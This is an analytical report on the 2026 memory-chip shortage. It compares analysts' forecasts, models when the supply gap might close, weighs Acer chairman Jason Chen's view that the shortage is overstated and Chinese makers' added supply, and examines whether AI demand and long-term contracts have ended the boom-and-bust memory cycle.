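Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said around the start of October that demand would exceed supply in 2027 and 2028 and that the market would become tighter than in 2026 (Slashdot, *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit*, 2026). Swain's *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (2026) reported that Micron had already committed most of its 2027 supply.

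On 27 October industry sources predicted that DRAM supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). This probably refers to the supply left for buyers without long-term agreements, since total output was growing. For example, if a maker produces 100 units and raises the share sold under such agreements from 40% to 65%, the supply left for other buyers falls from 60 units to 35, or by 42%, with total output unchanged.

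In November, many analysts became more pessimistic about prices. Most of the forecasts in the next table come from 赵's round-up of 27 November. Morgan Stanley's comes from 김 (2026), *반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들*, and TrendForce's comes from Morales (2026), *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*.

| Forecaster | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, 9 November | New factories start late in the year | More supply, lower profits |
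| Goldman Sachs, 22 November | DRAM supply 5.1% short, NAND 2.2% | DRAM supply 1.2% short, NAND 0.3% |
| GF Securities | DRAM prices level off from mid-year | DRAM prices could halve |
| BNP Paribas | DRAM and NAND prices fall from mid-year | – |
| Counterpoint | Prices may stabilise around mid-year | – |
| TrendForce | Prices stabilise | Prices fall |
| Bernstein and Nomura | Tight until the fourth quarter | Supply increases in 2028–2029 |
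| KB Securities | DRAM demand up 25%, supply up 18% | – |

Goldman changed its view of 2028 much more than its view of 2027. It still expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise 32% in 2027, but now expected them to fall 19% in 2028 instead of 5%, according to 张 (2026), in *强劲的2027、审慎的2028*. Goldman attributed the larger fall to faster growth in Chinese supply and weaker demand from phones and PCs. If DRAM cost $100 on average in 2026, it would cost $132 in 2027 and $107 in 2028, so PC buyers would still pay more in 2028 than in 2026.

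GF Securities, a Chinese brokerage, cut its forecast for contract price rises in the four quarters of 2027 from 10%, 7%, 5% and 3% to 6%, 3%, 0% and 0%. This lowers the forecast rise over the year from 27% to 9%. Even if prices then halved, DRAM would cost well over twice as much as in the autumn of 2025.

BNP Paribas analyst Karl Ackerman warned in June that memory prices could peak early, when most analysts expected supply to stay tight until around mid-2027 (SemiMedia's *Memory chip prices may peak sooner as AI-driven rally faces demand risks* (2026), which gives his employer as Raymond James). By November he expected memory's share of large technology companies' spending to peak at 40% in 2027 and fall to 27% by 2030. He pointed to less HBM in Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, falling PC and phone shipments, and new wafer supply.

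Jim Handy of the research firm Objective Analysis described a more extreme case, in which memory prices could return to 2024 levels if cloud companies cut AI spending (Lee (2026), in *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse*).

Samsung and SK Hynix shares fell sharply on 20 November amid fears of an AI bubble, according to *Samsung, SK hynix tumble as analysts split on chip outlook* (Choi, 2026). Goldman calculated that the two companies' share prices already reflected no growth in cloud companies' capital spending in 2028 and memory prices 40% below its earlier forecast. It still recommended both shares but cut its target prices by 30% and 43%.

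Sellers still expected the shortage to continue. Rißka's *Analysten vs. Hersteller* reported that in late November Micron said it could meet only about half of DRAM demand, and the computer maker Dell saw no sign of falling prices. Dell's view is useful because it buys a lot of memory, but Dell also benefits when customers expect no price cuts, since they have less reason to delay buying a PC. KB pointed out on 30 November that some customers had already paid deposits for chips due in 2028 and 2029 (金融界's *2028-29年存储过剩是伪命题？* (2026)).

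### How growth rates change the end date

A simple calculation shows why forecasters with similar information can give such different dates. Suppose supply is 20% below demand, about the size of the wafer shortfall that Chey estimated in March 2026. Demand is then 1.25 times supply, and if both grow at constant rates, the gap closes after:

*years = ln(1.25) ÷ ln((1 + supply growth) ÷ (1 + demand growth))*

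If supply grows 20% a year and demand grows 15%, supply gains about 4.3% on demand each year, and the gap closes after about 5.2 years. If supply grows 25% a year instead, the gap closes after 2.7 years. If both grow at the same rate, the gap never closes.

| Supply growth | Demand grows 10% | Demand grows 15% | Demand grows 20% | Demand grows 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 years | 5.2 years | Never | Never |
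| 25% | 1.7 years | 2.7 years | 5.5 years | Never |
| 30% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 2.8 years | 5.7 years |

If supply grew 20% a year and demand grew 15% from the end of 2026, the gap would close in early 2032. If demand grew 17% instead, the gap would close in late 2035. No forecaster can predict the growth of memory demand to within two percentage points for several years, so any precise end date for the shortage is unreliable.

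How long the shortage lasts depends as much on the starting gap as on growth rates. If the gap is 5.1%, as Goldman forecasts for 2027, it would close in about 15 months with supply growing 20% a year and demand 15%.

The gap would widen for as long as supply and demand grew at the rates UBS and KB gave for 2027. It can close only if demand growth later falls below supply growth. Micron expects supply to grow slightly more than 20% in both 2027 and 2028, so the disagreement about 2028 is largely over whether demand will grow by less than that. If demand grew 15% a year, supply would have to grow about 21.6% a year for a 20% gap at the end of 2026 to close by the end of 2030.

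#### What the calculation leaves out

The model calculates demand as what buyers would want if the price stayed the same, so it can still show a shortage for years after higher prices have reduced orders to what the factories can make.

Its end date is therefore closer to when prices could return to their starting level than to when buyers can get deliveries. Customers willing to pay more would probably notice an improvement much earlier.

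Prices also affect how long the recovery takes. When memory gets cheaper, phone and PC makers can restore the memory they cut from their devices, which raises demand again and slows the fall in prices. High prices encourage memory makers to install more tools, so supply growth may speed up after a few years. Long periods of high prices can also lead engineers to design products that permanently need less memory. Some of the initial 20% gap may be double ordering, which would disappear once buyers trusted their suppliers again.

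### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts made in 2025 and early 2026 mostly underestimated how far prices would rise, but by mid-2026 some were too high. The price outcomes in the table are TrendForce's later figures or forecasts for conventional DRAM. The output outcomes are Counterpoint's figures for growth in bits sold in the third quarter of 2026. KB's capacity forecast comes from Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix Named Top Semiconductor Picks for 2026* (2025), and Daishin's output forecasts come from Digital Today.

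| Forecast | Made in | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| KB: DRAM prices, fourth quarter of 2025 | October 2025 | Up 10–15% | Up 45–50% |
| KB: DRAM production capacity, 2026 | December 2025 | Up 7.7% | Bits sold up about 4% |
| TrendForce: DRAM prices, first quarter of 2026 | January 2026 | Up 55–60% | Up 90–95% |
| Daishin: DRAM output, 2026 | Before mid-2026 | Up 20% | Bits sold up about 4% |
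| Daishin: NAND output, 2026 | Before mid-2026 | Up 17% | Bits sold up 14% |
| UBS: DDR prices, third quarter of 2026 | July 2026 | Up 32% | Up 13–18% |
| UBS: DDR prices, fourth quarter of 2026 | July 2026 | Up 18% | Up 10–15% (forecast) |

UBS first forecast a 17% rise in the third quarter, which was about right, but then nearly doubled its forecast just as price rises were slowing. Forecasters seem to have given too much weight to the latest few months. The pessimism of November 2026 could be a similar overreaction, this time to falling spot and share prices.

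Daishin's DRAM forecast was probably less wrong than it looks, because it was for output rather than sales. Chipmakers had been selling old stock in 2025, so sales could grow more slowly than production. Daishin also warned that too much investment could cause a sharp rise in output in 2027, when Micron's Idaho factory and SK Hynix's Yongin factory would open. By September it expected the shortage to be worse in 2027, which fits the factories' schedules better.

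KB's estimates of the share of orders that customers receive are hard to reconcile. It put the figure at about 60% for DRAM in December 2025 and 50% for memory in June 2026 (Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix Have Only Risen Halfway*). In November it expected large customers to receive about 70% in 2027. If demand grows 25% and supply 18%, a buyer that receives 50% of its order one year should receive only 47% the next. Large customers may receive a larger share of their orders than others, but KB's figures do not clearly support its claim that 2027 will be the tightest year in history.

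KB's advice to buy the shares had also done badly by late November. Between 9 September and 23 November, Samsung's closing share price fell 34%, from 270,250 won to 177,500 won, and SK Hynix's fell 42%, from 1,856,000 won to 1,085,000 won. KB could still be right about memory supply in 2027, because investors were already looking ahead to 2028.

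## Acer's objection and the supply from Chinese memory makers

On 19 September 2026, Jason Chen, the chairman and chief executive of the large PC maker Acer, told reporters in Taiwan that most memory was no longer short and that the shortage could not possibly last until 2030. SK Hynix's chief executive had given that date three weeks earlier, and KB Securities had predicted a record shortage for 2027 twelve days before Chen spoke. Chen's case depends partly on how much memory Chinese companies can add to the supply.

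### Chen's argument

The fullest account of his remarks is MoneyDJ's *記憶體真的缺貨？陳俊聖* (2026). Together with what he told DIGITIMES and other newspapers, they form an argument in four steps:

1. Only high-end parts are scarce. DDR4 and ordinary DDR5 are plentiful, and DDR4 has already become cheaper.
2. More supply is on its way. A chip factory takes one and a half to two years to build, so projects that began when memory became tight in late 2025 should deliver around mid-2027. Chinese makers are expanding too.
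3. Memory makers predict a long shortage because they want to keep their high profit margins.
4. The shortage will therefore end well before 2030, and PC prices will start to fall in the second half of 2027.

The third step comes from *Acer CEO says memory makers are hyping 2030 shortage fears* (Morales, 2026). *Chinese memory supply is disruptive to pricing, Acer's Jason Chen says* (Lee, 2026) reports that Chen also found some suppliers' price increases hard to justify. TechRadar's *Is the RAM crisis overblown?* quotes his best-known sentence, "It's impossible for the shortage to last until 2030!", translated from Taiwan's Economic Daily News.

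Chen still expected Acer to raise its prices by 5–20% in the fourth quarter, depending on how much memory and storage a model contains, and again in early 2027. PC prices would peak around the middle of that year, lagging behind memory prices because PC makers still hold expensive parts, according to GenK's *Thiếu bộ nhớ đến năm 2030 là điều không thể* (2026).

### Is ordinary memory plentiful?

Chen described a confused market in which some sellers quoted high prices while others hurried to sell cheaply. GenK, citing a Taiwanese newspaper, adds that suppliers wanting to sell parts to PC makers outnumbered buyers.

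Chen is probably right that Acer could get most of the memory it wanted. Memory makers were delivering the volumes they had agreed with PC makers, which needed fewer chips as their sales fell. Acer's parts inventory had also reached a record by June, according to DIGITIMES's *宏碁備料推升庫存創高* (2026), and he said in September that it was still close to its highest level ever.

But Acer was paying several times the 2025 price, so full deliveries don't show that factories could meet demand at the old price.

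Chen's claim about falling DDR4 prices is also doubtful, because the contract price set a record in September. He may have been describing traders selling surplus chips, which would fit his description of a market where prices differ widely on the same day.

### How much CXMT can add

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *ChangXin Memory reaches 10% of global DRAM market in Q2* (2026). Its share fell to 9% in the third quarter, compared with 5% a year earlier (박 (2026), in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%*).

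CXMT's third-quarter revenue was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), about seven times as much as a year earlier, mostly because of higher prices. If its prices rose 5.3-fold, as conventional DRAM prices did overall, it shipped a third to a half more bits, allowing for a stronger yuan. The whole industry's bits grew by only about 4%. If CXMT made 6% of the world's bits in 2025, it accounts for more than half of that growth.

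Chen was right that Chinese supply was growing quickly, but its growth seems to have slowed just before he spoke. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's revenue rose 19% from the second quarter to the third. Contract prices rose 13–18% in the same period, which implies that CXMT sold only a few per cent more bits.

CXMT also charged high prices. Its gross margin was 87% in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026), and 89.5% in the third. At the third-quarter margin, chips that sold for 100 yuan cost about 10.5 yuan to make. CXMT could halve its prices and still have a gross margin of 79%, so it could afford a price war. But it had little reason to start one in 2026, because its shipments were reportedly booked until the end of 2027. By November it had also signed long-term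 supply agreements with several large customers, Zhang reported.

CXMT has three factories for 300 mm wafers, and its chief executive, Cao Kanyu, said in November that they were being used more fully and producing fewer faulty chips. CXMT can therefore still get more memory from its existing plants. The company is not short of money. It listed its shares in Shanghai in July and, according to *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit* (Li, 2026), expected a net profit of almost $20 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

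The table shows the effect of further growth, assuming the world makes 100 units of DRAM a year, CXMT makes 10 of them and PCs use 15.

| Growth in CXMT's output | Extra units | Addition to world supply | Compared with what PCs use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.5% | 17% |
| 50% | 5 | 5% | 33% |
| 100% | 10 | 10% | 67% |

Chinese supply could thus help PC makers a lot without easing the overall shortage much. KB expected DRAM demand to grow 25% in 2027 and supply to grow 18%. If every other maker increased output by 18%, CXMT would have to increase its own by 88% in one year just to stop the gap from widening. And PC makers won't get all the extra chips, since CXMT already earns more from servers than from phones.

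Neil Shah of Counterpoint thought CXMT's share could be very different within a year, but only if the company could expand enough to supply PC makers and perhaps large foreign customers (Chen Qingrui (2026), in *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier*). The same article says CXMT's market share grew 716% to 7%. The 716% must refer to revenue, because Counterpoint had put CXMT's share a year earlier at 4%, and a 716% rise to 7% would require a starting share below 1%.

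### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of equipment to Chinese factories that make DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or NAND with 128 or more layers. Chinese makers also can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron use EUV for their newest DRAM. A factory without it can print a layer in several passes on older machines, but this takes longer and makes faults more likely.

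CXMT has gone below 18 nanometres anyway, though its chips are less dense than its rivals'. In early 2025 TechInsights examined a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip that CXMT had made with a 16-nanometre process. The die measured 67 square millimetres, which works out to 0.239 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.436 for the 1b process. A CXMT wafer held about 55% as many bits as a 1b wafer, so 100,000 more wafers a month at CXMT would add about as much memory as 55,000 at SK Hynix. CXMT has probably narrowed the gap since. TrendForce wrote that by the end of August 2026 CXMT had reportedly begun mass production of LPDDR6, the newest memory for phones.

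The controls have slowed Chinese makers but not stopped them. YMTC, the largest Chinese NAND maker, has needed special permission to buy American technology since December 2022, when the US government put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. It still shipped 16% of the world's NAND bits in the third quarter of 2026. In September 2025 it registered a company for a third factory in Wuhan. That factory is unlikely to produce much before 2028, because a shell and cleanroom take about two years to build.

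YMTC could do more to end the NAND shortage than CXMT could to end the DRAM shortage. Morgan Stanley expected NAND supply to fall 9% short of demand in 2027. If YMTC's share of supply would otherwise still be 16%, it could close that gap alone by increasing its output by about 60%. That is a large increase for one year, but the other makers are adding capacity too.

#### HBM

Chinese companies are much further behind in HBM. CXMT has been developing HBM3, while its competitors sell HBM4, which is two generations newer. 박 reports that Counterpoint expects CXMT's market share to fall further as Samsung and SK Hynix ship more HBM4.

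PC makers could be hurt if CXMT catches up. The United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024, so Chinese designers of AI processors need a domestic supplier. If CXMT moved wafers to HBM, it would have fewer for ordinary DRAM, as happened at Samsung and SK Hynix.

### Apple and the PC makers

Large PC brands rushed to order from CXMT in July. In August, Shah still described foreign customers as an opportunity, which suggests that they weren't yet a big part of CXMT's business.

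They have a reason to be cautious, because from December 2027 US law will bar government agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from CXMT or YMTC. A PC maker that sells to those agencies will have to use the chips only in other models or avoid them altogether. The ban begins at about the time Chen expects PC prices to be falling.

In September, Apple was considering CXMT as a supplier, according to TechSpot's *Acer CEO says PC prices could fall by 2027*. CXMT was on a Pentagon list of companies it links to the Chinese military. The listing makes buying CXMT's chips politically awkward for Apple but does not forbid it. In 2022 Apple dropped a plan to use YMTC's flash in some iPhones after criticism in Washington.

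An order from Apple to CXMT would not by itself increase the total supply of memory. CXMT would have fewer chips for PC makers, while Samsung and SK Hynix would have more LPDDR to sell to others, or spare wafers to make something else. PC makers would gain only if the Korean companies used those wafers for PC memory, but they might well use them for server memory instead.

### The factories due in 2027

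Chen's estimate of one and a half to two years is about right for a building and its cleanroom, but installing the tools and reaching full output take longer. A factory started in late 2025 might open by the end of 2027 and reach full capacity a year or more later.

Micron's Idaho and Tongluo factories are due to start around mid-2027, as Chen says, but both had a head start over a typical project. His timetable is therefore more accurate for the first wafers in 2027 than for a large increase in supply.

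### Do memory makers exaggerate?

SK Hynix has a motive. In the third quarter, selling the same volume at 10% lower prices would have cut its operating profit by more than 10 trillion won. The industry's history also gives buyers reason to be suspicious. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix, as SK Hynix was then called, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002.

A motive does not show that the forecast is false, and Chen offered no evidence that memory makers privately expect the shortage to end sooner. SK Hynix is building factories that won't open until 2029, which would be odd if it expected a glut in 2028. But it plans to install tools in stages according to demand, so it has committed to less than the headline investment figures. Gartner's independent forecast of tight DRAM supply through 2030 is better evidence against Chen's accusation.

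According to TechSpot's headline, Chen accused "rivals" of profiting from the shortage, but memory makers are Acer's suppliers, so Acer has an interest in lower memory prices. If a laptop contains $600 worth of memory, a 10% discount saves Acer $60 per machine. A buyer is more likely to get that discount if it convinces its suppliers that prices are about to fall.

Chen's forecast also suits Acer. He told suppliers that the shortage was ending, but told customers that PCs would get more expensive until mid-2027, which gives them a reason to buy now. Both statements may be true.

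Acer's record inventory complicates its position, because the parts it already owns would lose value if prices fell. On 4 September, Chen presented low-priced inventory as an advantage in a difficult market, according to SETN's *宏碁：記憶體漲幅減緩* (2026). Two weeks later, he stressed that Acer was not hoarding cheap parts to wait for higher prices and adjusted its purchases as the market changed.

### The replies

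Chen's remarks alarmed people in Taiwan who owned shares in memory companies. The sharpest reply from the industry came from Pua Khein-Seng, the chief executive of Phison, which makes SSDs and their controller chips. He said on 24 September that "only Acer" was not suffering (NOWnews's *記憶體到底缺不缺？* (2026)). In July he had called a severe shortage inevitable, because AI use would grow enormously over two years while factories took time to build (TechNews's *潘健成示警* (2026)).

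Pua's remark is a fair warning against judging the whole market by one company with a record stock of parts. Three days before Chen spoke, the heads of Fairphone, Jolla and Framework said they were struggling to get enough chips. But Phison benefits from high NAND prices, and Chen's forecast has since been most accurate for NAND.

Guo Zherong, a Taiwanese investment analyst, argued that AI was an irreversible trend that would keep memory in short supply, and told investors not to buy Acer shares. He suggested that Chen was envious of companies such as Wistron, whose share price had risen eightfold after it moved into AI servers (SETN's *郭哲榮怒了* (2026)), though envy on Chen's part would not show how much DDR5 was for sale.

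In SETN's *股民聽到「記憶體不缺」嚇壞* (2026), another analyst, Zhou Daiyun, agreed with Chen about PC memory but said that server memory and HBM were still scarce. He advised investors to worry only if cloud companies' capital spending, HBM contract prices and memory companies' gross margins all weakened at the same time.

The three largest makers do not seem to have answered Chen by name, though SK Hynix and Micron both kept predicting a long shortage.

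### Can both men be right?

Zhou's distinction works well for HBM. PCs can't use HBM, so HBM customers could be waiting for chips while shops have plenty of laptop memory.

It works less well for DDR5, because server and PC modules can often use the same dies. If PC makers had more DDR5 than they wanted while cloud companies were short of it, Samsung would put new dies into server modules until PC makers were short too. A surplus of ordinary DDR5 in September could therefore disappear within a few months without any change in PC sales.

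DDR4 and Chinese-made PC memory are better protected from this, because DDR4 doesn't fit new servers and many American cloud companies would be reluctant to use Chinese chips. If CXMT keeps expanding and foreign cloud companies stay away, PC makers outside the US government market could have their own supply at lower prices. This is the most plausible way for Chen to be right about PCs while Kwak Noh-jung, SK Hynix's chief executive, is right about AI.

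They still disagree about whether memory as a whole will be in short supply until the end of 2030. Kwak's July forecast was narrower, covering only SK Hynix's own customers, so it could come true even if Chen is right.

"Impossible" is too strong, because Chen's evidence concerned PC parts in one month and factories due in 2027. It gives some reason to expect lower PC prices by 2028, but very little indication of how much memory AI companies will want in 2030.

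### Prices since September

Both forecasts allowed for more expensive PCs in late 2026, so higher laptop prices can't show which is right. Memory prices are a better test, because Chen said ordinary memory was already plentiful.

| | If Chen is right | If SK Hynix is right | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR4, contract | Falls | Rises | Record in September, probably higher since |
| PC DRAM, contract | Levels off | Rises | Up 13–18% in the fourth quarter (forecast) |
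| 16-gigabit DDR5, spot | Steady or lower | Rises | From $24.80 to $60.33 |
| NAND, contract | Levels off or falls | Rises | Slower rise, with a fall of up to 5% forecast for early 2027 |

DRAM has so far gone against Chen. The two DDR5 spot prices may not be comparable, but contract prices kept rising too.

He did better on NAND, though cuts in Chinese cloud companies' orders probably had more to do with this than new Chinese supply.

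His most testable claim is that Acer might pay less to hold memory and SSDs in 2027 than in 2026, according to Up Media's *記憶體真的缺貨？宏碁董座曝市場真相* (2026). If he was comparing yearly averages, DRAM prices would have to fall very steeply. On TrendForce's figures and forecasts, conventional DRAM prices in the fourth quarter of 2026 will be about 27% above the year's average, and will rise by another 13% or so by mid-2027. For the 2027 average to be lower than the 2026 average, prices in the second half of 2027 would have to be nearly 60% below their mid-year level.

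If Chen was comparing 2027 with late 2026, a much smaller fall in prices would be enough. By late November, BNP Paribas expected prices to fall from mid-2027. In September, few others besides Sigmaintell had shared Chen's view of 2027.

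## Whether AI has ended the boom-and-bust cycle

Jason Chen expects the factories now under construction to bring memory prices down, as new factories did after earlier booms. In August 2026 Kwak Noh-jung and Chey Tae-won argued that AI had changed this pattern, which the industry calls the memory cycle. If they are wrong, a glut could begin well before 2030.

### How a shortage turns into a glut

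A memory maker usually decides to build a factory when prices are high, because it has plenty of cash and its customers are asking for more chips. Its rivals do the same for the same reasons. Suppose the market is 10 units short and demand will grow by another 6 before any new factory opens. During the boom, three makers each start building a factory for 8 units, hoping to win most of the new business. Each factory is smaller than the 16-unit gap, but all three open at about the same time and together add 24 units.

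Once a factory exists, its owner has a reason to keep it running even at a loss. Suppose a chip costs $3 to make, with $1.50 covering its share of the building and tools and $1.50 covering materials, power and staff. If the price falls to $2, the maker loses $1 on each chip. But the money for the building and tools is already spent, so each chip still brings in $0.50 more than the maker would save by not producing it. The price may have to fall to about $1.50 before makers gain by stopping production.

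Buyers make the fall steeper by using up their stocks before they order again. Eventually the makers cut production and stop buying tools, demand catches up, and the next shortage begins with few new factories on the way. The cycle continues because it takes a long time to turn a decision to expand into more chips.

### The falls after 2018 and in 2022–2023

The table shows the last two downturns. The prices are contract prices for the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip.

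| | After 2018 | 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Price before the fall | $8.19 (September 2018) | $4.10 (September 2021) |
| Lowest price | $2.81 (late 2019) | $1.30 (September 2023) |
| Fall | 66% | 68% |
| SK Hynix operating profit before | 20.8 trillion won (2018) | 12.4 trillion won (2021) |
| SK Hynix operating profit at the bottom | 2.7 trillion won (2019) | Loss of 7.7 trillion won (2023) |

The boom of 2017 and 2018 also depended on data centres. Cloud companies bought more memory than they immediately needed, then paused their buying late in 2018. SK Hynix's profit fell 87% in a year, although cloud computing kept growing quickly, with Amazon's cloud revenue rising 37% in 2019.

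The later fall came after people had bought their pandemic laptops and phones. SK Hynix lost 1.8 trillion won in the third quarter of 2023 but earned 7 trillion a year later, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix posts record profit*. It had responded to the slump by cutting its 2023 investment to less than half the 2022 level.

In October 2025, SK Hynix said the current boom differed from the one eight years earlier, partly because DRAM makers now find it harder to raise output, Asiae reported. That is a good reason to expect a longer shortage, but customers could still pause their purchases again.

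### What Chey and Kwak said

Chey made the strongest version of the claim on 10 July, when he told reporters in New York that chips had certainly stopped following their old cycle (이). By 13 August he had softened it, telling an interviewer that the cycle had become much longer but had not disappeared (董).

Two weeks later, in Indiana, Kwak predicted that demand in the next downturn would decline slowly or level off instead of dropping sharply. He acknowledged that there could be difficulties if AI had already peaked, 财联社 reported.

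Kwak was talking about demand, which often holds up in a memory bust while prices collapse. In 2019 the industry shipped more bits of DRAM than in 2018, but its revenue fell by more than a third. So Kwak could be right about a slow decline in demand, and SK Hynix's prices could still fall by half.

Chey's August version is easier to believe because this boom has already lasted longer than many forecasters expected. But a longer boom also gives every maker more time to build capacity, so the glut that follows could be bigger.

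### Growing demand for AI

On the October results call, SK Hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, cited forecasts that cloud companies' capital spending would grow by more than 60% in 2027. He also expected the market for AI data-centre infrastructure to grow by about 40% a year until 2030 (董), which would make it almost four times as large as in 2026. In July, Chey argued that AI companies have to store larger KV caches as people use more tokens, and he doubted that any new technology would stop the total stored from growing.

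However, AI companies buy most of their memory to expand. Suppose they have 100 units of memory installed and need 140 a year later, so they buy 40. If their needs then grow by 20%, to 168, they buy only 28. Memory sales fall by 30% even though use is still rising quickly. Replacing old machines would soften the fall. A slowdown like this would be enough to start a downturn, and something similar happened with cloud computing in 2019.

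By July investors were worried about a slowdown, because some cloud companies were considering leasing out data centres and more efficient AI models were appearing. SK Hynix replied that both would help companies get more use and income from their equipment, according to Dolphin Research's *SK hynix (Trans): LTAs include deposits; capacity adds won't cause immediate oversupply* (2026). This is plausible for efficient models, which make AI cheaper and attract more users. Leasing is more ambiguous, since a company may rent out a data centre because the rent is good or because it built more than it needs.

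AI companies also have to fund their spending. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, hardly changed in two months and nearly 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter. The company planned to spend around $750 billion on computing power, 15 times that revenue (Park (2026), in *KOSPI's 7-day rally derailed by OpenAI revenue concerns*).

Competition from Anthropic was one of the main reasons given for OpenAI's shortfall. Customers who switch between the two companies still create demand for memory, so OpenAI's bad quarter is weak evidence that total demand is slowing. It is stronger evidence that some planned data centres may lack funding.

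### Chips made to order

Kwak expected a milder downturn mainly because memory is moving from entirely standard products to partly and eventually fully customised ones (赵). If a maker produces only what a customer has ordered, unsold chips can't pile up. SK Hynix made an early form of this argument in October 2025, when it said the market was moving towards ordering first and producing later, especially in HBM (Alpha Spread's *SK Hynix Inc*).

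The argument applies to only a small part of the business. HBM made up roughly an eighth of Samsung's and SK Hynix's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the rest came from DDR5 and other standard products, which a customer can buy from any maker whose chips it has approved. Even custom HBM is customized mainly in the control chip at the bottom of the stack, and the DRAM dies above it are much the same for every customer.

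Customisation can also make a cancelled order more expensive. Samsung or SK Hynix can sell an unwanted DDR5 module to someone else, but a stack built around one company's control chip may have no other buyer.

The bigger problem is that chipmakers can move wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM. TrendForce expects HBM to use 30% of DRAM wafers by the end of 2027. At a trade ratio of 3, every 100 wafers would then yield 70 units of ordinary DRAM and 10 of HBM. If HBM customers cut their orders by a third, the makers could move 10 wafers back to ordinary DRAM, raising its output from 70 units to 80, or 14%, without a new factory. A drop in HBM orders could therefore cause a glut of PC and server memory some months later, even if no unsold HBM piled up.

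### Long-term agreements

The supply agreements are the most substantial change from earlier cycles. On 23 April 2026 SK Hynix said it was reviewing a new format for them (Digital Today (2026)). By 29 July it had finished negotiating with about ten customers but declined to say what share of its sales the agreements covered, according to The Investor's *Chipmaker secures five-year supply deals as HBM demand drives capacity expansion*. In October it had agreements with 14 customers and gave a figure for that share.

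#### Half of capacity, or everything to 2029?

Ganglani reported that the figure of more than 50% of capacity for 2027 and 2028 comes from SK Hynix's earnings presentation. Some headlines instead used "sold out through 2029", which comes from the managers' answer to a Goldman Sachs analyst on the call and includes volumes still under negotiation.

The distinction between the two figures was easy to miss. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판* (박, 2026) quotes a shorter version of the answer, in which the agreements alone account for everything through 2029, but later separates the two.

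The presentation's figure is the better measure of signed contracts. SK Hynix also plans to keep about half of its capacity under agreements in later years and adjust how it uses the rest as the market changes, according to 박. That would be hard to do if it had already sold everything, so "sold out" seems to mean that managers are confident of finding buyers.

SK Hynix had been right about the shortage before. In October 2025 it said its HBM, other DRAM and NAND were "virtually sold out" through 2026, according to *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (The Korea Times, 2025). But this did not lock in prices, which then rose steeply.

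#### What customers have promised

Customers commit to buying certain volumes, usually for five years, and pay deposits. Prices follow the market within a range that SK Hynix agrees with each customer, and the terms differ by customer and product (권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). Some customers are already discussing extensions. Terms for 2027 HBM are firmer, with volumes and prices already settled, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*.

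A price range limits SK Hynix's gains as well as its losses. Its second-quarter revenue was 79.3 trillion won, below the 84 trillion analysts expected. Some analysts blamed cautious price increases for the shortfall, particularly under long-term agreements, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Posts Record 2Q Results but Misses Estimates* (2026). The limit can't have been very tight in the third quarter, when the company's average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the high 20s and its results beat brokers' forecasts.

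Whether customers keep to the agreements in a bust will depend partly on the size of their deposits. For example, a customer might have promised to pay at least $60 per chip and put down $10. If the market price fell to $30, the customer would still owe $50 per chip, so it could save $20 by giving up the deposit and buying elsewhere. With a $30 deposit, it would save nothing by doing so. SK Hynix has described the deposits but has not disclosed their size. The company could also sue a customer that backed out, or refuse to supply it in the next shortage.

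#### What the agreements could save

SK Hynix's operating costs in the third quarter were 21.3 trillion won. The table shows what that quarter's operating profit would have been at lower prices, with the same volumes and costs. The last column assumes that half of sales are under agreements with a minimum price an illustrative 30% below the third-quarter level, and that every customer honors its agreement.

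| Fall in market price | Profit without agreements | Profit with half of sales under agreements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 trillion won | 83.3 trillion won |
| 50% | 31.0 trillion won | 41.5 trillion won |
| 68%, as in 2021–2023 | 12.2 trillion won | 32.0 trillion won |
| 90% | Loss of 10.8 trillion won | 20.5 trillion won |

Even without agreements, SK Hynix would still make a profit if prices fell as steeply as they did last time. Its costs would also drop somewhat, since it pays a tenth of its operating profit to employees as bonuses. But prices could fall further this time. A return from August's $25 to the 2023 low of $1.30 would be a 95% drop, although prices are unlikely to fall that low while makers can earn more by cutting production.

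The agreements could make the swings worse for the rest of the market. If the agreements cover half of demand and those customers have to keep buying the same amount, a 10% fall in total demand means a 20% fall in demand from everyone else. Customers with more chips than they need might also resell them, which would push the spot price down further.

Five-year agreements signed in 2026 end in 2031, so many customers will be free to bargain again at about the same time, shortly after the last year of SK Hynix's forecast.

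#### What happened to earlier contracts

Memory makers also had long-term agreements before the last downturn. In December 2021, Micron told investors that annual agreements on volume covered more than 75% of its revenue, up from about 10% five years earlier. In the financial year ending in August 2023, Micron's revenue fell by half, to $15.5 billion, and it lost $5.8 billion. The agreements usually left prices to quarterly negotiation, and customers with full warehouses cut their orders despite them.

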